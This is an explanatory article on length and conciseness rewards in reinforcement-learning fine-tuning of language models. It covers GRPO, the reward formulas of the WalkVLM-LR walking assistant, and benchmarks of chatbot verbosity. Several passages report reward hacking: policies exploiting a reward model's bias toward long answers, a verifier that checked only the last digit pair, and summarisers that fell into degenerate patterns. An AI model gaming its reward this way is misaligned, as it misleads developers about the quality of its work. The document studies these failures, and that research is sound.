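# Length and conciseness rewards in reinforcement-learning fine-tuning of language models

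## What does it mean to reward a language model for being brief?

In reinforcement-learning fine-tuning, a program gives each response a language model writes a score, called the reward, then adjusts the model to make high-scoring responses more likely. Developers can make part of the reward depend on length, for instance by subtracting points for every word over a limit, or by giving full marks at a target length and fewer for longer or shorter responses. They do this because models trained without a length-based reward often write more than the task needs. Whether a shorter response is better depends on the reader, and a formula can only approximate that.

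Suppose a blind woman is walking along a pavement, using a phone assistant whose model turns camera images into spoken reminders. Ten metres ahead, a bicycle is blocking the right-hand half of the pavement. The model could produce "Bicycle ahead on the right, keep left," or it could produce "You are walking on a paved footpath in a shopping street, with trees along the kerb and a few people in the distance. There is a bicycle parked ahead on the right-hand side, so you may wish to keep left." Both reminders are true and contain the warning. Which should get the higher score?

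Most people would choose the short reminder. At 150 words a minute, the long one takes sixteen seconds to say, and the word "bicycle" comes after about ten. Someone walking at 1.2 metres a second has reached the bicycle by then. "Careful." is even shorter, but the walker has to guess which way to step. *Less Redundancy* (Li, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) describes how long reminders keep blind walkers from understanding quickly and adjusting in time, while very short ones leave out essential facts. Its walking assistant, WalkVLM-LR, learned from four handwritten reward formulas. The street videos came from a dataset of 12,000 annotated clips from Europe and Asia, which *WalkVLM* (2024) had introduced for this task.

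### Where the reward comes from

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it assigns a probability to every token that could come next, and a program draws one, repeating until it draws a special token that ends the response. In reinforcement learning, the rule that assigns these probabilities is called the policy. If the ending token had a one-in-ten chance at every step, responses would average ten tokens. Lowering that chance to one in forty would raise the average to forty. No separate setting controls length, so training changes it by shifting many small probabilities like these.

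In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to reproduce responses that people wrote. In reinforcement learning, it generates its own responses and receives a numerical reward, usually one number for each whole response. The reward can come from a learned model, a correctness check, or a formula.

A reward model is a second model, trained on human or AI judgements about which of two responses is better. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) gives the usual assumption behind it:

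P(a preferred to b) = σ(R(a) − R(b)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

If response a scores one point more than response b, the formula gives a 73% chance that a judge prefers a. Reward models suit qualities that nobody knows how to write down as a rule, but they are approximations, and length is one source of error. *Semantically-Aware Rewards for Open-Ended R1 Training in Free-Form Generation* (Li, Chang and colleagues, 2025) observes that the scores of general reward models often reflect a response's length more than its content. Such a model might well rank the forty-word reminder first.

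A verifiable reward comes from an automatic check of correctness, such as whether the final answer matches the known one or the code passes its tests. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, recommends such checks wherever a task allows them. A program gives the same answer the same score every time and uses almost no compute, and fluent prose does not affect the score. Open-ended helpfulness mostly can't be checked this way, as the guide acknowledges, because there is no answer key for something like a good description of a street.

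A hand-built reward is a formula that the designers wrote, such as closeness to a target length, a count of keywords, or overlap with a reference answer. Surveys commonly group such formulas with correctness checks. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), for example, puts all rule-based rewards in one class and language models acting as judges in another. The difference between a check and a formula matters a good deal for brevity. Checking that a sum comes to 14 measures more or less what the designers want. A word count is just as exact, but designers who reward a reminder for having seven words only hope that this length goes along with what they want.

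Real training runs mix these sources. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) describes how the makers of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, first trained the model with rule-based rewards for accuracy, format and language consistency, then added reward models for helpfulness and safety in a later stage.

### How GRPO turns scores into updates

Most work on length rewards uses Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced it as a variant of an earlier algorithm, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), that needs fewer computing resources. PPO uses a second network, typically about as large as the policy, to estimate the expected reward. GRPO drops that network and compares each response's reward with the rewards of other responses to the same prompt.

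The program first takes one prompt and samples a group of G responses from the current policy. *DeepSeekMath* used groups of 64; groups of four or eight are common in smaller experiments. It then scores every response and converts each score r_i into an advantage:

A_i = (r_i − mean(r)) / std(r)

Here mean(r) and std(r) are the average and the standard deviation of the rewards in that group. Suppose the model produces four reminders for the bicycle scene, and a check pays 1 for naming the obstacle with its correct side and 0 otherwise. Two pass, so the rewards are 1, 1, 0, 0 and the mean is 0.5. Each reward lies 0.5 from the mean, and the four squared deviations add up to 1. The sample standard deviation divides that sum by G − 1 = 3 and takes the root, which gives 0.577. The two good reminders get an advantage of 0.5 / 0.577 ≈ 0.87 and the two bad ones −0.87. Yamani, in *Advanced Understanding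 of Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) in DeepSeekMath*, obtains the same figures in code. (Dividing by four instead would give advantages of 1 and −1. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, also follow the sample convention: their groups of two come out at ±0.71.)

After this normalization, the advantages depend only on how the rewards in a group compare with one another. Rewards of 10, 10, 0, 0 produce the same advantages as 1, 1, 0, 0. Rewards of 1, 0, 0, 0 produce 1.5 for the success and −0.5 for each failure, so training reinforces a good response more strongly when good responses are rare in the group. If all four rewards are equal, every advantage is zero and the group contributes nothing to learning.

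Dividing by the standard deviation can magnify a small length reward. If all four reminders pass the check and a length term adds 0.01 to the two shorter ones, the rewards are 1.01, 1.01, 1 and 1, and the advantages are again 0.87 and −0.87. The 0.01 for brevity now has as much effect as the difference between a right reminder and a wrong one, because nothing else separates the rewards in the group. Current software makes this division optional, partly because it distorts the weight of easy and hard prompts, according to Hugging Face's *GRPO Trainer* documentation.

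Every token in a response then receives that response's advantage. If the long reminder scores below average, the update lowers the probability of both "bicycle" and "trees". Training can separate the useful words from the padding only over many groups, in which some responses mention the bicycle without the trees.

The update itself has two brakes. For each token the program computes a ratio ρ, the token's probability under the new policy divided by its probability under the old one, and counts the smaller of these two quantities:

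ρ · A and clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A

When ε is 0.2, the clip function limits the ratio to between 0.8 and 1.2. In Yamani's example, the probability of a correct response rises from 0.5 to 0.7, giving a ratio of 1.4, which is clipped to 1.2. With an advantage of 0.87, the response contributes 1.04 to the objective instead of 1.21, and raising its probability further in that step doesn't increase the contribution. For a response with a negative advantage, lowering the probability further has no benefit once the ratio falls below 0.8.

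Training can also limit changes to the policy with a penalty on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the new policy has moved from a fixed reference policy, usually the model before reinforcement learning. *DeepSeekMath* estimates the divergence at each token as x − log x − 1, where x is the reference policy's probability for the token divided by the new policy's. The estimate is zero when the two probabilities are equal and positive otherwise. If training has doubled a token's probability from 0.25 to 0.5, then x is 0.5 and the estimate is 0.19. *DeepSeekMath* multiplies the estimate by 0.04, so the penalty for this token is less than 0.01, which is small compared with an advantage of 0.87. Many developers now omit the penalty, and Hugging Face's software sets its coefficient to zero by default. Yamani warns that a weak penalty gives the policy more room to exploit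 a flawed reward.

Finally, the program averages these terms over the tokens in each response, then over the responses in the group, and changes the model's weights to raise this average. Dividing by the length of each response has side effects. The program then samples new responses and repeats the process.

### Informativeness against cost

GRPO does not determine what score a response should get, but older work in the philosophy of language offers guidance. *Logic and Conversation* (Grice, 1975) treats talk as a cooperative activity with rules that speakers ordinarily follow. Two of these rules, grouped under Quantity, are that a contribution should be as informative as its purpose requires, and no more informative than that. Grice compares this to mending a car, where a helper asked for four screws should hand over four, not two or six. He lists "Be brief" separately, under Manner, because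 a speaker can waste words without adding information.

Grice had doubts about the second rule. He wrote that saying too much might not be a breach of cooperation "but merely a waste of time." He also saw an answer to this, which is that hearers may assume the extra information has a point and look for it. The woman on the pavement has no time to waste, and if she hears about trees along the kerb, she could reasonably wonder whether a branch hangs in her way.

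The Rational Speech Act framework puts numbers on this trade. Scontras, Tessler and Franke (2021), in *A practical introduction to the Rational Speech Act modeling framework*, define the utility of an utterance u, for a speaker who wants to convey a state of the world s, as

U(u; s) = log P(s | u) − C(u)

P(s | u) is the probability that a listener who takes the words literally arrives at s, and C(u) is the cost of the utterance. The paper's example has a blue square, a blue circle and a green square. A speaker who means the blue circle can say "blue", which gives the literal listener a 50% chance of picking it, or "circle", which raises the chance to 100%. If both words have the same cost, "circle" is better, and in the framework's simplest setting the model speaker chooses it twice as often as "blue".

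The same calculation works for the pavement example. Suppose the obstacle is equally likely to be on the left, in the middle, on the right, or across the whole path, and the walker only needs to know which. "Careful." fits all four cases, so she guesses the right one with probability 0.25, which has a natural logarithm of −1.39. Either full reminder raises that probability to 1, which has a logarithm of 0. We still need to set the penalty for each word.

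| Reminder | Words | log P(s \| u) | Utility at 0 per word | Utility at 0.05 per word | Utility at 0.25 per word |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Careful." | 1 | −1.39 | −1.39 | −1.44 | −1.64 |
| "Bicycle ahead on the right, keep left." | 7 | 0 | 0 | −0.35 | −1.75 |
| The forty-word description | 40 | 0 | 0 | −2.00 | −10.00 |

With no penalty per word, the two full reminders score the same. At a penalty of 0.05 per word, the seven-word reminder wins comfortably. Above about 0.23 per word, "Careful." scores higher, even though it doesn't tell her what to be careful about. A length penalty in a reward has the same weakness, because someone must choose its size. If it is too small, the model has little reason to be brief, and if it is too large, the model is rewarded for leaving out information the reader needs.

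The seven-word reminder is partly redundant, since "on the right" already implies "keep left". If the listener takes words strictly literally, "keep left" adds to the length penalty without adding information. *When redundancy is useful* (2019) instead treats words as somewhat unreliable guides to what the speaker means, so an extra word can add information, and it weights informativeness and the penalty separately. For example, suppose that in traffic noise she catches each of the two cues with probability 0.8, independently. She then catches at least one with probability 0.96. The second cue adds 0.18 to the log-probability, which is more than its penalty of 0.10 at 0.05 per word.

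The framework describes how people choose words and was not proposed as a training reward, but comparing length rewards with it shows what they leave out. A program can count words but cannot observe P(s | u), the probability that this particular listener understood, so designers have to substitute keywords or similarity to a reference answer. A word count also ignores order, although the long reminder would do far less harm if it mentioned the bicycle in its first sentence. Finally, the whole calculation depends on the list of things she needs to know. If she had asked what kind of street she was in, only the forty-word reminder would have answered her.

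### Answers and reasoning traces

Many current models work through a problem in a reasoning trace, which the user may never read, before they answer. In the tool-use experiments of Liu and colleagues, for instance, the required output format keeps the reasoning in one marked block and the final response in another. In papers, "response length" may mean the number of tokens in the reasoning, in the final response, or in both together.

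A long answer takes the user's time and attention, while a long reasoning trace takes computation and delays the answer. At fifty tokens a second, 500 tokens of reasoning delay even a seven-word reminder by ten seconds. The trace doesn't inform the user directly, so it is worth generating only if it improves the answer. A penalty on total length rewards the model equally for cutting a word from either part, although shortening the trace may make the answer less accurate and shortening the answer may leave out useful information.

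Longer reasoning traces do not reliably improve accuracy. *Does Verbose Chain-of-Thought Really Help?* (2026) compared traces that followed the same plan and differed only in wordiness. In ordinary samples from one small Qwen model, longer traces were wrong more often (a correlation of −0.25 between length and correctness), largely because the model wrote more on problems it found hard. When the plan was held fixed, the correlation was about zero. A few models without reasoning training were still slightly more accurate with longer traces on school-level arithmetic. Restatements never distinguished correct attempts from incorrect ones, but steps that tested or verified a result did in several models.

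Habits from the reasoning trace can also appear in the answer. *Ministral 3* (2026), a technical report on a family of small models, describes how the developers tried to teach the chat versions to reason at greater length by adding long traces to their supervised training data. Scores on science and mathematics tests rose, but the chat answers contained a lot of internal monologue and backtracking, which the developers judged unnatural in a general-purpose assistant.

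Length inflation is growth in response length during training without a matching gain in quality. In *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs*, Li, Lou and colleagues (2026) trace it to different causes depending on how responses are scored. The policy exploits a reward model's bias towards long answers, while under a correctness check it writes ever longer reasoning for a slightly better chance of being right.

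The first of these is a case of reward hacking, which means raising the measured reward without serving the reward's purpose. Exact checks do not rule it out. In an experiment in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026), a model had to replace each of six digits with a pair of digits from a table, but the checking program checked only the last pair. A response with five wrong pairs and a correct sixth received the same reward as a fully correct one.

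## How is a reward for conciseness, fluency, keywords and accuracy built?

Li and colleagues' walking assistant, WalkVLM-LR, has two parts. Qwen2-VL-2B-Instruct, a vision-language model with 2 billion parameters, takes in camera images and writes the reminders. A smaller classifier uses the same image features to rate the danger of the scene and decide whether the walker needs a reminder. Li and colleagues used the four reward formulas to train only the language model. They trained the classifier separately, on hand-labelled frames from 20 walking videos.

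Its reinforcement learning consisted of one epoch of GRPO on the full Walking Awareness Dataset, which holds about 13 hours of footage. The annotators filmed a fifth of it and took the rest from YouTube. Two of the four rewards compare the model's reminder with the sample's annotation, which a GPT model helped to rephrase. The model could write up to 700 tokens per response, so the token limit did almost nothing to keep reminders short.

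### The four formulas

The Simplicity Reward depends only on length:

R_simplicity = r_max − ((L − L₀) / L₀)²

Here L is the length of the response, L₀ is the ideal length, and r_max is the reward for hitting the ideal exactly. If the ideal is 20 words, a 10-word response loses 0.25 points, a 40-word response loses 1, and a 100-word response loses 16. An empty response loses only 1 point, which is the maximum penalty for being too short. The penalty for being too long has no limit, and at 700 words it would reach 1,156 points. Because the formula penalizes an empty response so lightly, the other rewards have to give the model a reason to write anything.

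The Fluency Reward combines two measurements. Perplexity (PPL) measures how improbable a text is under a language model:

PPL = 2^(−(1/N) · Σ log₂ P(xᵢ))

N is the number of words, and P(xᵢ) is the probability the model gave to word i. A perplexity of 20 means that the words were, on average, as hard to predict as a draw from 20 equally likely ones. The other measurement is n-gram diversity (D). An n-gram is a sequence of n consecutive words, and D is the number of distinct n-grams in the response divided by the total number, so it falls when the response repeats itself. The reward is

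R_fluency = D / (D + PPL)

Perplexity cannot go below 1 and diversity cannot exceed 1, so this reward never exceeds 0.5. It also changes little when perplexity is high. With full diversity, halving perplexity from 40 to 20 raises the reward by only about 0.02, from 0.024 to 0.048, while halving it from 4 to 2 adds 0.13. The diversity term does little to discourage repetition, because the reward depends only on the ratio of perplexity to diversity. If repetition halves a response's diversity, the reward stays the same as long as perplexity halves too, and repetition tends to lower perplexity by making text easier to predict.

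The Accuracy Reward compares the response with the annotation in two ways and adds the results:

R_accuracy = cosine similarity + mean token accuracy

Cosine similarity measures how closely two vectors point in the same direction, with 1 as the maximum. A pretrained text encoder produces the vectors, one from the response and one from the annotation. Mean token accuracy is much stricter, because it is the share of positions where the response and the annotation have identical tokens.

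Suppose the annotation for the bicycle scene is "Bicycle ahead on the right, move left," and each word is one token. The short reminder, "Bicycle ahead on the right, keep left," matches it at six of seven positions, so it scores 0.86. If the model puts "Careful" in front, the reminder is at least as good a warning, but every later word shifts by one place and none of the eight positions match.

The Keywords Reward counts important words:

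R_keywords = (1/n) · Σᵢ Σ f(s), where the inner sum runs over the synonyms s of keyword i

A program extracts n keywords from the annotation and finds their synonyms, and f(s) is the frequency of each synonym in the response. Li and colleagues do not specify whether "frequency" means a count or a share of all the words. If it is a count, the seven-word and forty-word reminders both score 1 with the keywords "bicycle", "right" and "left", and repeating a keyword raises the score. If it is a share, the short reminder scores 0.143 and the long one 0.025, so the keyword reward acts as a second length penalty.

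### Scoring four reminders

The table below is a worked example with assumed settings, not data from Li and colleagues. It uses an ideal length of 20 words, a maximum simplicity reward of 1, keyword counts, equal weights and the invented annotation above. It also assumes a perplexity of 40 for the terse reminders and 20 for the forty-word description, full diversity throughout, and cosine similarities of 0.9 and 0.7. Sums are calculated from the unrounded terms.

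| Reminder | Simplicity | Fluency | Accuracy | Keywords | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Bicycle ahead on the right, keep left." | 0.58 | 0.02 | 1.76 | 1.00 | 3.36 |
| "Careful, bicycle ahead on the right, keep left." | 0.64 | 0.02 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 2.56 |
| "Bicycle ahead on the left, move right." | 0.58 | 0.02 | 1.61 | 1.00 | 3.22 |
| The forty-word description | 0.00 | 0.05 | 0.70 | 1.00 | 1.75 |

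The short reminder scores 1.6 points higher than the forty-word description, as the designers would want. Accuracy accounts for about two thirds of the gap and length for the rest, while fluency slightly favors the description.

However, the reminder that sends the walker into the bicycle scores higher than the correct one that begins with "Careful", because it contains all the right keywords and only two of its words are out of place. To reverse this ranking, the text encoder would have to lower the wrong reminder's similarity from 0.9 to about 0.25, which is unlikely for two sentences made of exactly the same words. A swapped direction is about the worst possible error in this task, and Li and colleagues list wrong directions among their system's recurring failures.

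### The missing constants

Li and colleagues do not state the ideal length, the maximum reward, the weights on the four rewards or the rule that combines them. Readers therefore cannot repeat the training from the paper alone, though the code that Li and colleagues released may include these details.

The missing maximum, r_max, is harmless if the program simply adds the rewards, because it then raises the reward of every response in a GRPO group by the same amount and leaves the advantages unchanged. The ideal length matters far more. In a passage on running the model on phones, Li and colleagues mention that typical walking-assistant prompts are under 20 tokens long, so 20 is a reasonable guess. With an ideal of 10, the forty-word description would lose 9 points instead of 1, and length would outweigh everything else in the table.

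It is also unclear whether the probabilities for perplexity come from a fixed language model or from the policy itself. If they come from the policy, perplexity would be low, because a policy usually gives its own output fairly high probability. The fluency reward changes quickly in that range, so training could raise it by making the policy assign higher probability to whatever it already writes.

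Other researchers do publish these values. *Follow the Clues, Frame the Truth* (2026), which trains a model to recognise emotions, rescales every reward to between 0 and 1 and lists weights from 0.5 for output format to 4.0 for accuracy, chosen by a coarse search on validation data. *MedCaseAgent* (2026), which trains a model to write case reports of rare diseases, gives four of its six rewards a weight of 0.20 and the two formatting rewards 0.10, because the model learns correct formatting early. Its developers also retrained the model with other weights. The model averaged 71.68 across four test measures with the default weights, and 69.83 when they removed the reward for retrieving the exact source documents. Li and colleagues report no such test for WalkVLM-LR, which would show how much its results depend on the chosen weights.

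### Test results

Li and colleagues scored the reminders with three automatic measures. ROUGE measures the word overlap between the reminder and the annotation, and ROUGE-L uses the longest sequence of words that appears in both in the same order, allowing gaps. Keyword density is the frequency of the annotation's keywords and their synonyms in the reminder. For the GPT Score, a GPT-4 model rates the fluency and conciseness of both the reminder and the annotation, and the score is the ratio of the two ratings.

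| Model | Training on the task | ROUGE-L | Keyword density | GPT Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | none | 0.087 | 0.263 | not given |
| Doubao-seed-1-6-flash | none | 0.105 | 0.270 | 0.537 |
| Qwen2-VL-2B | supervised | 0.390 | 0.447 | 0.643 |
| Kimi-VL-A3B | supervised | 0.393 | 0.459 | 0.662 |
| DeepSeek-VL2-Small | supervised | 0.390 | 0.447 | 0.755 |
| WalkVLM-LR | GRPO with four rewards | 0.406 | 0.576 | 0.776 |

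The most informative comparison is with the supervised Qwen2-VL-2B, since WalkVLM-LR started from the same model. WalkVLM-LR's ROUGE-L is higher by 4%, its GPT Score by 21% and its keyword density by 29%. The two training runs also differed in that the supervised one adjusted only a small set of added weights and used images with up to two and a half times as many pixels. Its length is unclear because the main text gives one epoch and the appendix two. Li and colleagues don't report the spread across repeated runs, so the smallest gaps, such as 0.776 against DeepSeek's 0.755, are hard to interpret.

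The largest gain is in keyword density, which is almost the same quantity as the Keywords Reward. The gain confirms that GRPO increased what it was trained to increase, but not that the reminders became more informative. If density means keywords per word, cutting 22% of the words while keeping every keyword would raise it from 0.447 to 0.576 without adding any information.

The GPT Score has a similar limit because it measures fluency and conciseness, which are two of the four rewarded qualities. It comes from a different model rather than the reward formulas, so it is better evidence than keyword density that the text reads well. But it doesn't test whether a reminder is true, and a false one such as "Bicycle ahead on the left, move right" is as fluent and concise as the correct version.

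ROUGE is closer to an outside check, although it uses the same annotations as the Accuracy Reward. It also depends heavily on length, because ROUGE-1 in its usual form is twice the number of shared words divided by the combined length of the two texts. The short bicycle reminder shares six words with the seven-word annotation and scores 12/14, or 0.86. The forty-word description contains the same six words but scores 12/48, or 0.25 (counting "right-hand" as two words). The low ROUGE scores of GPT-4o and the other untrained models therefore show mainly that their descriptions were long, since a long description could mention every obstacle and still score 0.1.

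WalkVLM-LR did much worse in difficult scenes, where a walker would most need its reminders. Li and colleagues had a larger vision-language model pick out test frames that looked dangerous, such as dark or crowded streets. On these frames, the reminders resembled the annotations less (ROUGE-L fell to 0.214), keyword density fell to 0.312 and the GPT Score fell to 0.568. WalkVLM-LR still outperformed the other models they tested there.

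A separate test compared human labels with the danger ratings from the classifier that decides when to speak. The classifier reached an F1 score of 0.670, against 0.505 for the earlier *WalkVLM* model. F1 combines missed cases and false alarms, and a perfect score is 1. The four rewards did not affect this result. Apart from a study with seven volunteers, all the evidence for the rewards comes from automatic evaluation.

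### Removing one reward at a time

To see what each reward contributed, Li and colleagues trained four more models, each without one of the rewards (an ablation). The last row below is the supervised Qwen2-VL-2B from their main results.

| Training | ROUGE-2 | ROUGE-L | GPT Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four rewards | 0.310 | 0.406 | 0.776 |
| Without simplicity | 0.229 | 0.345 | 0.469 |
| Without fluency | 0.266 | 0.382 | 0.447 |
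| Without accuracy | 0.247 | 0.368 | 0.672 |
| Without keywords | 0.254 | 0.393 | 0.651 |
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 0.279 | 0.390 | 0.643 |

Removing the Simplicity Reward lowered ROUGE-L more than removing any other reward, including the one that compares reminders with the annotations. Li and colleagues attribute this to excessive verbosity, which fits the way ROUGE penalises long text. The training curves also suggest that length was the easiest to learn, because the Simplicity Reward rose sharply at the start and then levelled off while accuracy and fluency kept climbing. A squared penalty would produce that pattern. If the untrained model writes 100 words and the ideal is 20, it can gain 16 points by writing less, which is more than it can gain from any improvement in wording.

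The effect of the Fluency Reward is harder to explain. Removing it cut the GPT Score from 0.776 to 0.447, the largest drop in the table, yet it contributed only a few hundredths of a point in the worked example. Perhaps it had a large weight in training, or the program normalised each reward separately before adding them. The policy may also have scored its own text, which would have made perplexities low and the term more variable. We can't tell which explanation is right without the missing constants.

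The table doesn't fully support Li and colleagues' conclusion that each reward has its intended effect, because it omits length and keyword density, which two of the four rewards target. It doesn't show how many words the Simplicity Reward cut, or whether the model would have become brief anyway by imitating short annotations through the Accuracy Reward. It also doesn't show whether keyword density rose because of the Keywords Reward or because the output got shorter. Removing the Keywords Reward lowered the GPT Score by 0.125, even though that score doesn't rate keywords, so the rewards clearly interact.

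All four versions with one reward removed also scored lower than supervised fine-tuning of the same model on ROUGE-2, which measures overlap in word pairs. Only the full set of rewards scored higher, perhaps because each reward offsets flaws in the others. The designers may also have chosen the ideal length and weights to suit all four rewards together and not adjusted them after removing one.

### Other ways to build the same terms

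Rewards of this kind predate GRPO, and earlier designs handled several of these weak points differently. Counting keywords cannot show whether the text around them tells the reader anything. *The Summary Loop* (Laban, Hsi and colleagues, 2021) tested for this when training a model to summarise news without example summaries. Its program picks the 15 words most characteristic of an article (frequent in it and rare elsewhere) and blanks out every occurrence there. A second model then tries to fill in the blanks using the summary. The coverage score is the share of blanks it fills correctly, minus the share it fills correctly without the summary.

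The subtraction matters because the second model can fill many blanks from the surrounding text alone. It filled 33% without a summary and 73% with human-written summaries averaging 46 words, for a coverage score of 0.39. With the first 46 words of the article, it filled only 65%, although those words matched the article exactly. The test can therefore reward a summary for conveying information in different words, unlike the position match in WalkVLM-LR.

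Longer summaries scored higher on coverage, with a correlation of 0.56 between length and the share of blanks filled. Laban and colleagues therefore set a word limit, training separate models for 10, 24 and 46 words. The total reward was five times the coverage score plus a fluency score. They compared each sampled summary's total reward with that of the summary the model produces when it always picks the most likely next word. This method is related to GRPO's comparison within a group, but is simpler.

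Some models soon began to hit the word limit mid-sentence, some repeated phrases, and one wrote every summary in the form "X talks with Y about the Z". Laban and colleagues subtracted 2 points from the reward whenever a program detected one of these patterns, about as much as a human-written summary earns for coverage. In the finished models, each pattern appeared in at most 5% of summaries.

Their fluency score came from a language model that they had fine-tuned on news. They froze this model and the blank-filling model during training, because models trained together could adapt to each other in ways that raise the reward without improving the text. They also rescaled the language model's log-probabilities to a usable range of roughly 0 to 1. The score still favoured conventional sentences. A human-written headline in clipped sports-page English scored 0.16, while one that formed a complete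 sentence scored 0.75. A good walking reminder is clipped too, so a probability-based fluency reward may discourage the style that suits the walker.

The 46-word model scored slightly higher than human-written summaries on both of its rewards, with 0.404 against 0.392 for coverage and 0.627 against 0.612 for fluency. The reward did not check whether a summary was true. The first author checked 200 summaries by hand, without knowing which system had written each one, and found that 24% of this model's summaries contradicted the article and 18% contained a badly formed sentence. The rates for an older supervised system that mostly copied from the article were 11% and 7%.

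Word-by-word matching can be less brittle than it is in WalkVLM-LR. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning for Unsupervised Controlled Text Generation* (Upadhyay, Sudhakar and Maheswaran, 2022) trains models to change a sentence's style but keep its content, for example by turning a complaint about bland pizza into praise. Each token receives a weighted sum of three rewards, with weights set by judgement at 2.0 for style, 1.0 for content and 0.5 for fluency. Systems from 2019 had already combined rewards in this way, but scored only whole sentences. The content reward checks whether a token, and the short phrases around it, occur within two positions of the same place in the original. A word in the middle of a sentence that has moved by one place still earns 0.6 out of 1. The paper bases its conclusions on crowd workers' separate ratings of style, content and fluency, because earlier work had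 found automatic measures less reliable.

The keyword count in WalkVLM-LR also has no penalty for irrelevance, so the trees and the distant people in the forty-word description do not lower the keyword score. Li, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Topic-Guided Reinforcement Learning with LLMs for Enhancing Multi-Document Summarization*, built a reward that does penalize irrelevant material. A language model lists the main topics of each source article and of the summary, and a text encoder measures how similar they are. Coverage is high when every source topic has a close match in the summary, and precision is high when every summary topic has a close match in the source. The reward is the harmonic mean of the two, which stays low if either is low. When they trained on news articles with coverage alone, precision fell from 0.681 to 0.671, and when they trained with precision alone, coverage fell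 from 0.542 to 0.534. Both changes are small but in the expected direction.

Li, Xu and colleagues still needed a length reward because summaries in early trials were up to five times the target length. They used exp(−|L − L₀| / L₀), which always lies between 0 and 1. With a target of 20 words, a 100-word response earns 0.02. A response can lose at most 1 point for length, whereas the squared formula would subtract 16 in this example. They weighted each reward by the inverse of its standard deviation and then doubled the topic weight. In their evaluation, GPT-4.1 judged which of two summaries better fitted the sources' topics. It preferred the trained model to the untrained one in 79 of 100 comparisons, or 69 when the order was reversed. This evaluation measures nearly the same thing as the reward, as keyword density does in WalkVLM-LR. However, two of the researchers read 200 summaries looking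 for repeated topic words and found no such pattern.

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *What to Edit Next*, used most of the same reward terms to train a model for Alibaba's Qwen App that suggests how a user might edit an image next. Their fluency term is the average log-probability under a fixed model, so halving perplexity always adds 0.69, whether it falls from 40 to 20 or from 4 to 2. Their length term stays at its maximum up to a limit, then declines to zero. The limit is higher for suggestions that name a specific object, but only if a checking model finds that object in the image, so the policy can't raise the limit by inventing one.

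Zhang and colleagues also reported side effects in their ablation. Rewards for user clicks, valid format, fluency and length raised the suggestions' expert rating, but redundancy within each list rose from 17.2% to 28.1%, and suggestions that didn't fit the image rose from 3.0% to 4.4%. After they added rewards for diversity and for consistency with the image, and rebalanced the weights during training, these rates fell to 8.8% and 0.9%. A model from another company, not used in training, judged whether suggestions fitted the image, and human experts checked 1,276 of its judgments.

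## Why do trained models write more than is needed?

A length reward like WalkVLM-LR's works against a tendency the model already has when training starts. Chat models often add background, caveats and offers of help to answers that could be one word long. Researchers have traced this tendency to reward models, to the judges that compare models, and to how the training loss is calculated.

### How much is too much?

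Borisov, Gröger and colleagues (2026), in *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?*, introduced YapBench, a set of 304 English prompts that need only a short response. Sixty of them have almost no content, such as "42" or "help", and call for a brief request to clarify. Another 126 ask for a single fact, and 118 ask for one line of code. For each prompt, the researchers wrote a baseline, which is the shortest response that is still correct, clear and sufficient. A response then scores

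max(0, L − B)

where L is its length in characters and B is the length of the baseline. For "Who wrote 1984?" the baseline is "George Orwell", which has 13 characters. "George Orwell wrote the novel 1984." has 35, so it scores 22. A model's overall index is the average of its median scores in the three categories. Reasoning traces don't count where the provider reports them separately.

| Model | Unclear prompts | Facts | Code | Index |
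|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 18 | 36 | 14 | 22.7 |
| GPT-4 | 44 | 28 | 81.5 | 51.2 |
| GPT-5.2 | 190 | 49.5 | 21 | 86.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 217.5 | 50.5 | 23 | 97 |
| GPT-5 | 272.5 | 8.5 | 21 | 100.7 |
| Gemini 3 Pro (preview) | 334.5 | 86.5 | 257 | 226 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 234.5 | 303 | 741 | 426.2 |
| GLM-4.5 | 1,199.5 | 985.5 | 2,096 | 1,427 |

GPT-3.5 Turbo, the oldest model in the table, ranked first for brevity among all 76 models tested, and GLM-4.5 ranked last. A model that is brief on one kind of prompt can be wordy on another. GPT-5 typically wrote 8.5 extra characters when asked for a fact, but 272.5 when given a prompt it could not interpret.

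Newer models were slightly wordier on average. Among the 57 models with known release dates, the correlation between date and index was 0.21, so date explains only about 4% of the variation. Within one developer's line, the index can rise or fall. OpenAI's models went from 51 for GPT-4 to 253 for GPT-4 Turbo, then fell to 101 for GPT-5 and 87 for GPT-5.2. The GLM series fell from 1,427 to 66 between versions 4.5 and 4.7. Swings of that size suggest that wordiness depends on training choices and is not a by-product of ability, and Borisov and colleagues interpret their results the same way. The published figures cover models from 2025 and earlier.

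YapBench does not check whether a response is right. A model that answers "Sydney" when asked for the capital of Australia gets a perfect score, because "Sydney" is shorter than the correct answer, "Canberra". The questions are easy enough that this should rarely matter. Nearly everyone would want a short response to the prompts, so the benchmark does not measure whether a model writes too much when someone asks for advice or an explanation.

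In *Brevity is the soul of sustainability*, Poddar, Koley and colleagues (2025) gave 12 models factual questions from five datasets. On questions from a search engine, the reference answers averaged 23 tokens and GPT-4o mini's averaged 128. Two of the researchers labelled 500 responses from ten models, phrase by phrase, to see what the extra text consisted of. Only 42% of the text answered the question. Additional helpful information made up 21%, irrelevant text 18%, explanations 11.5% and pleasantries about 5%. The small remainder was repetition, although the two annotators disagreed most about where it began.

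Over half the text went beyond the answer, but a good part of that could be useful to some readers. The Llama 3 and Phi-3 models produced much of the irrelevant text, which is harder to justify. Poddar and colleagues also found that about 19% of responses did not begin with the answer, usually because pleasantries came first.

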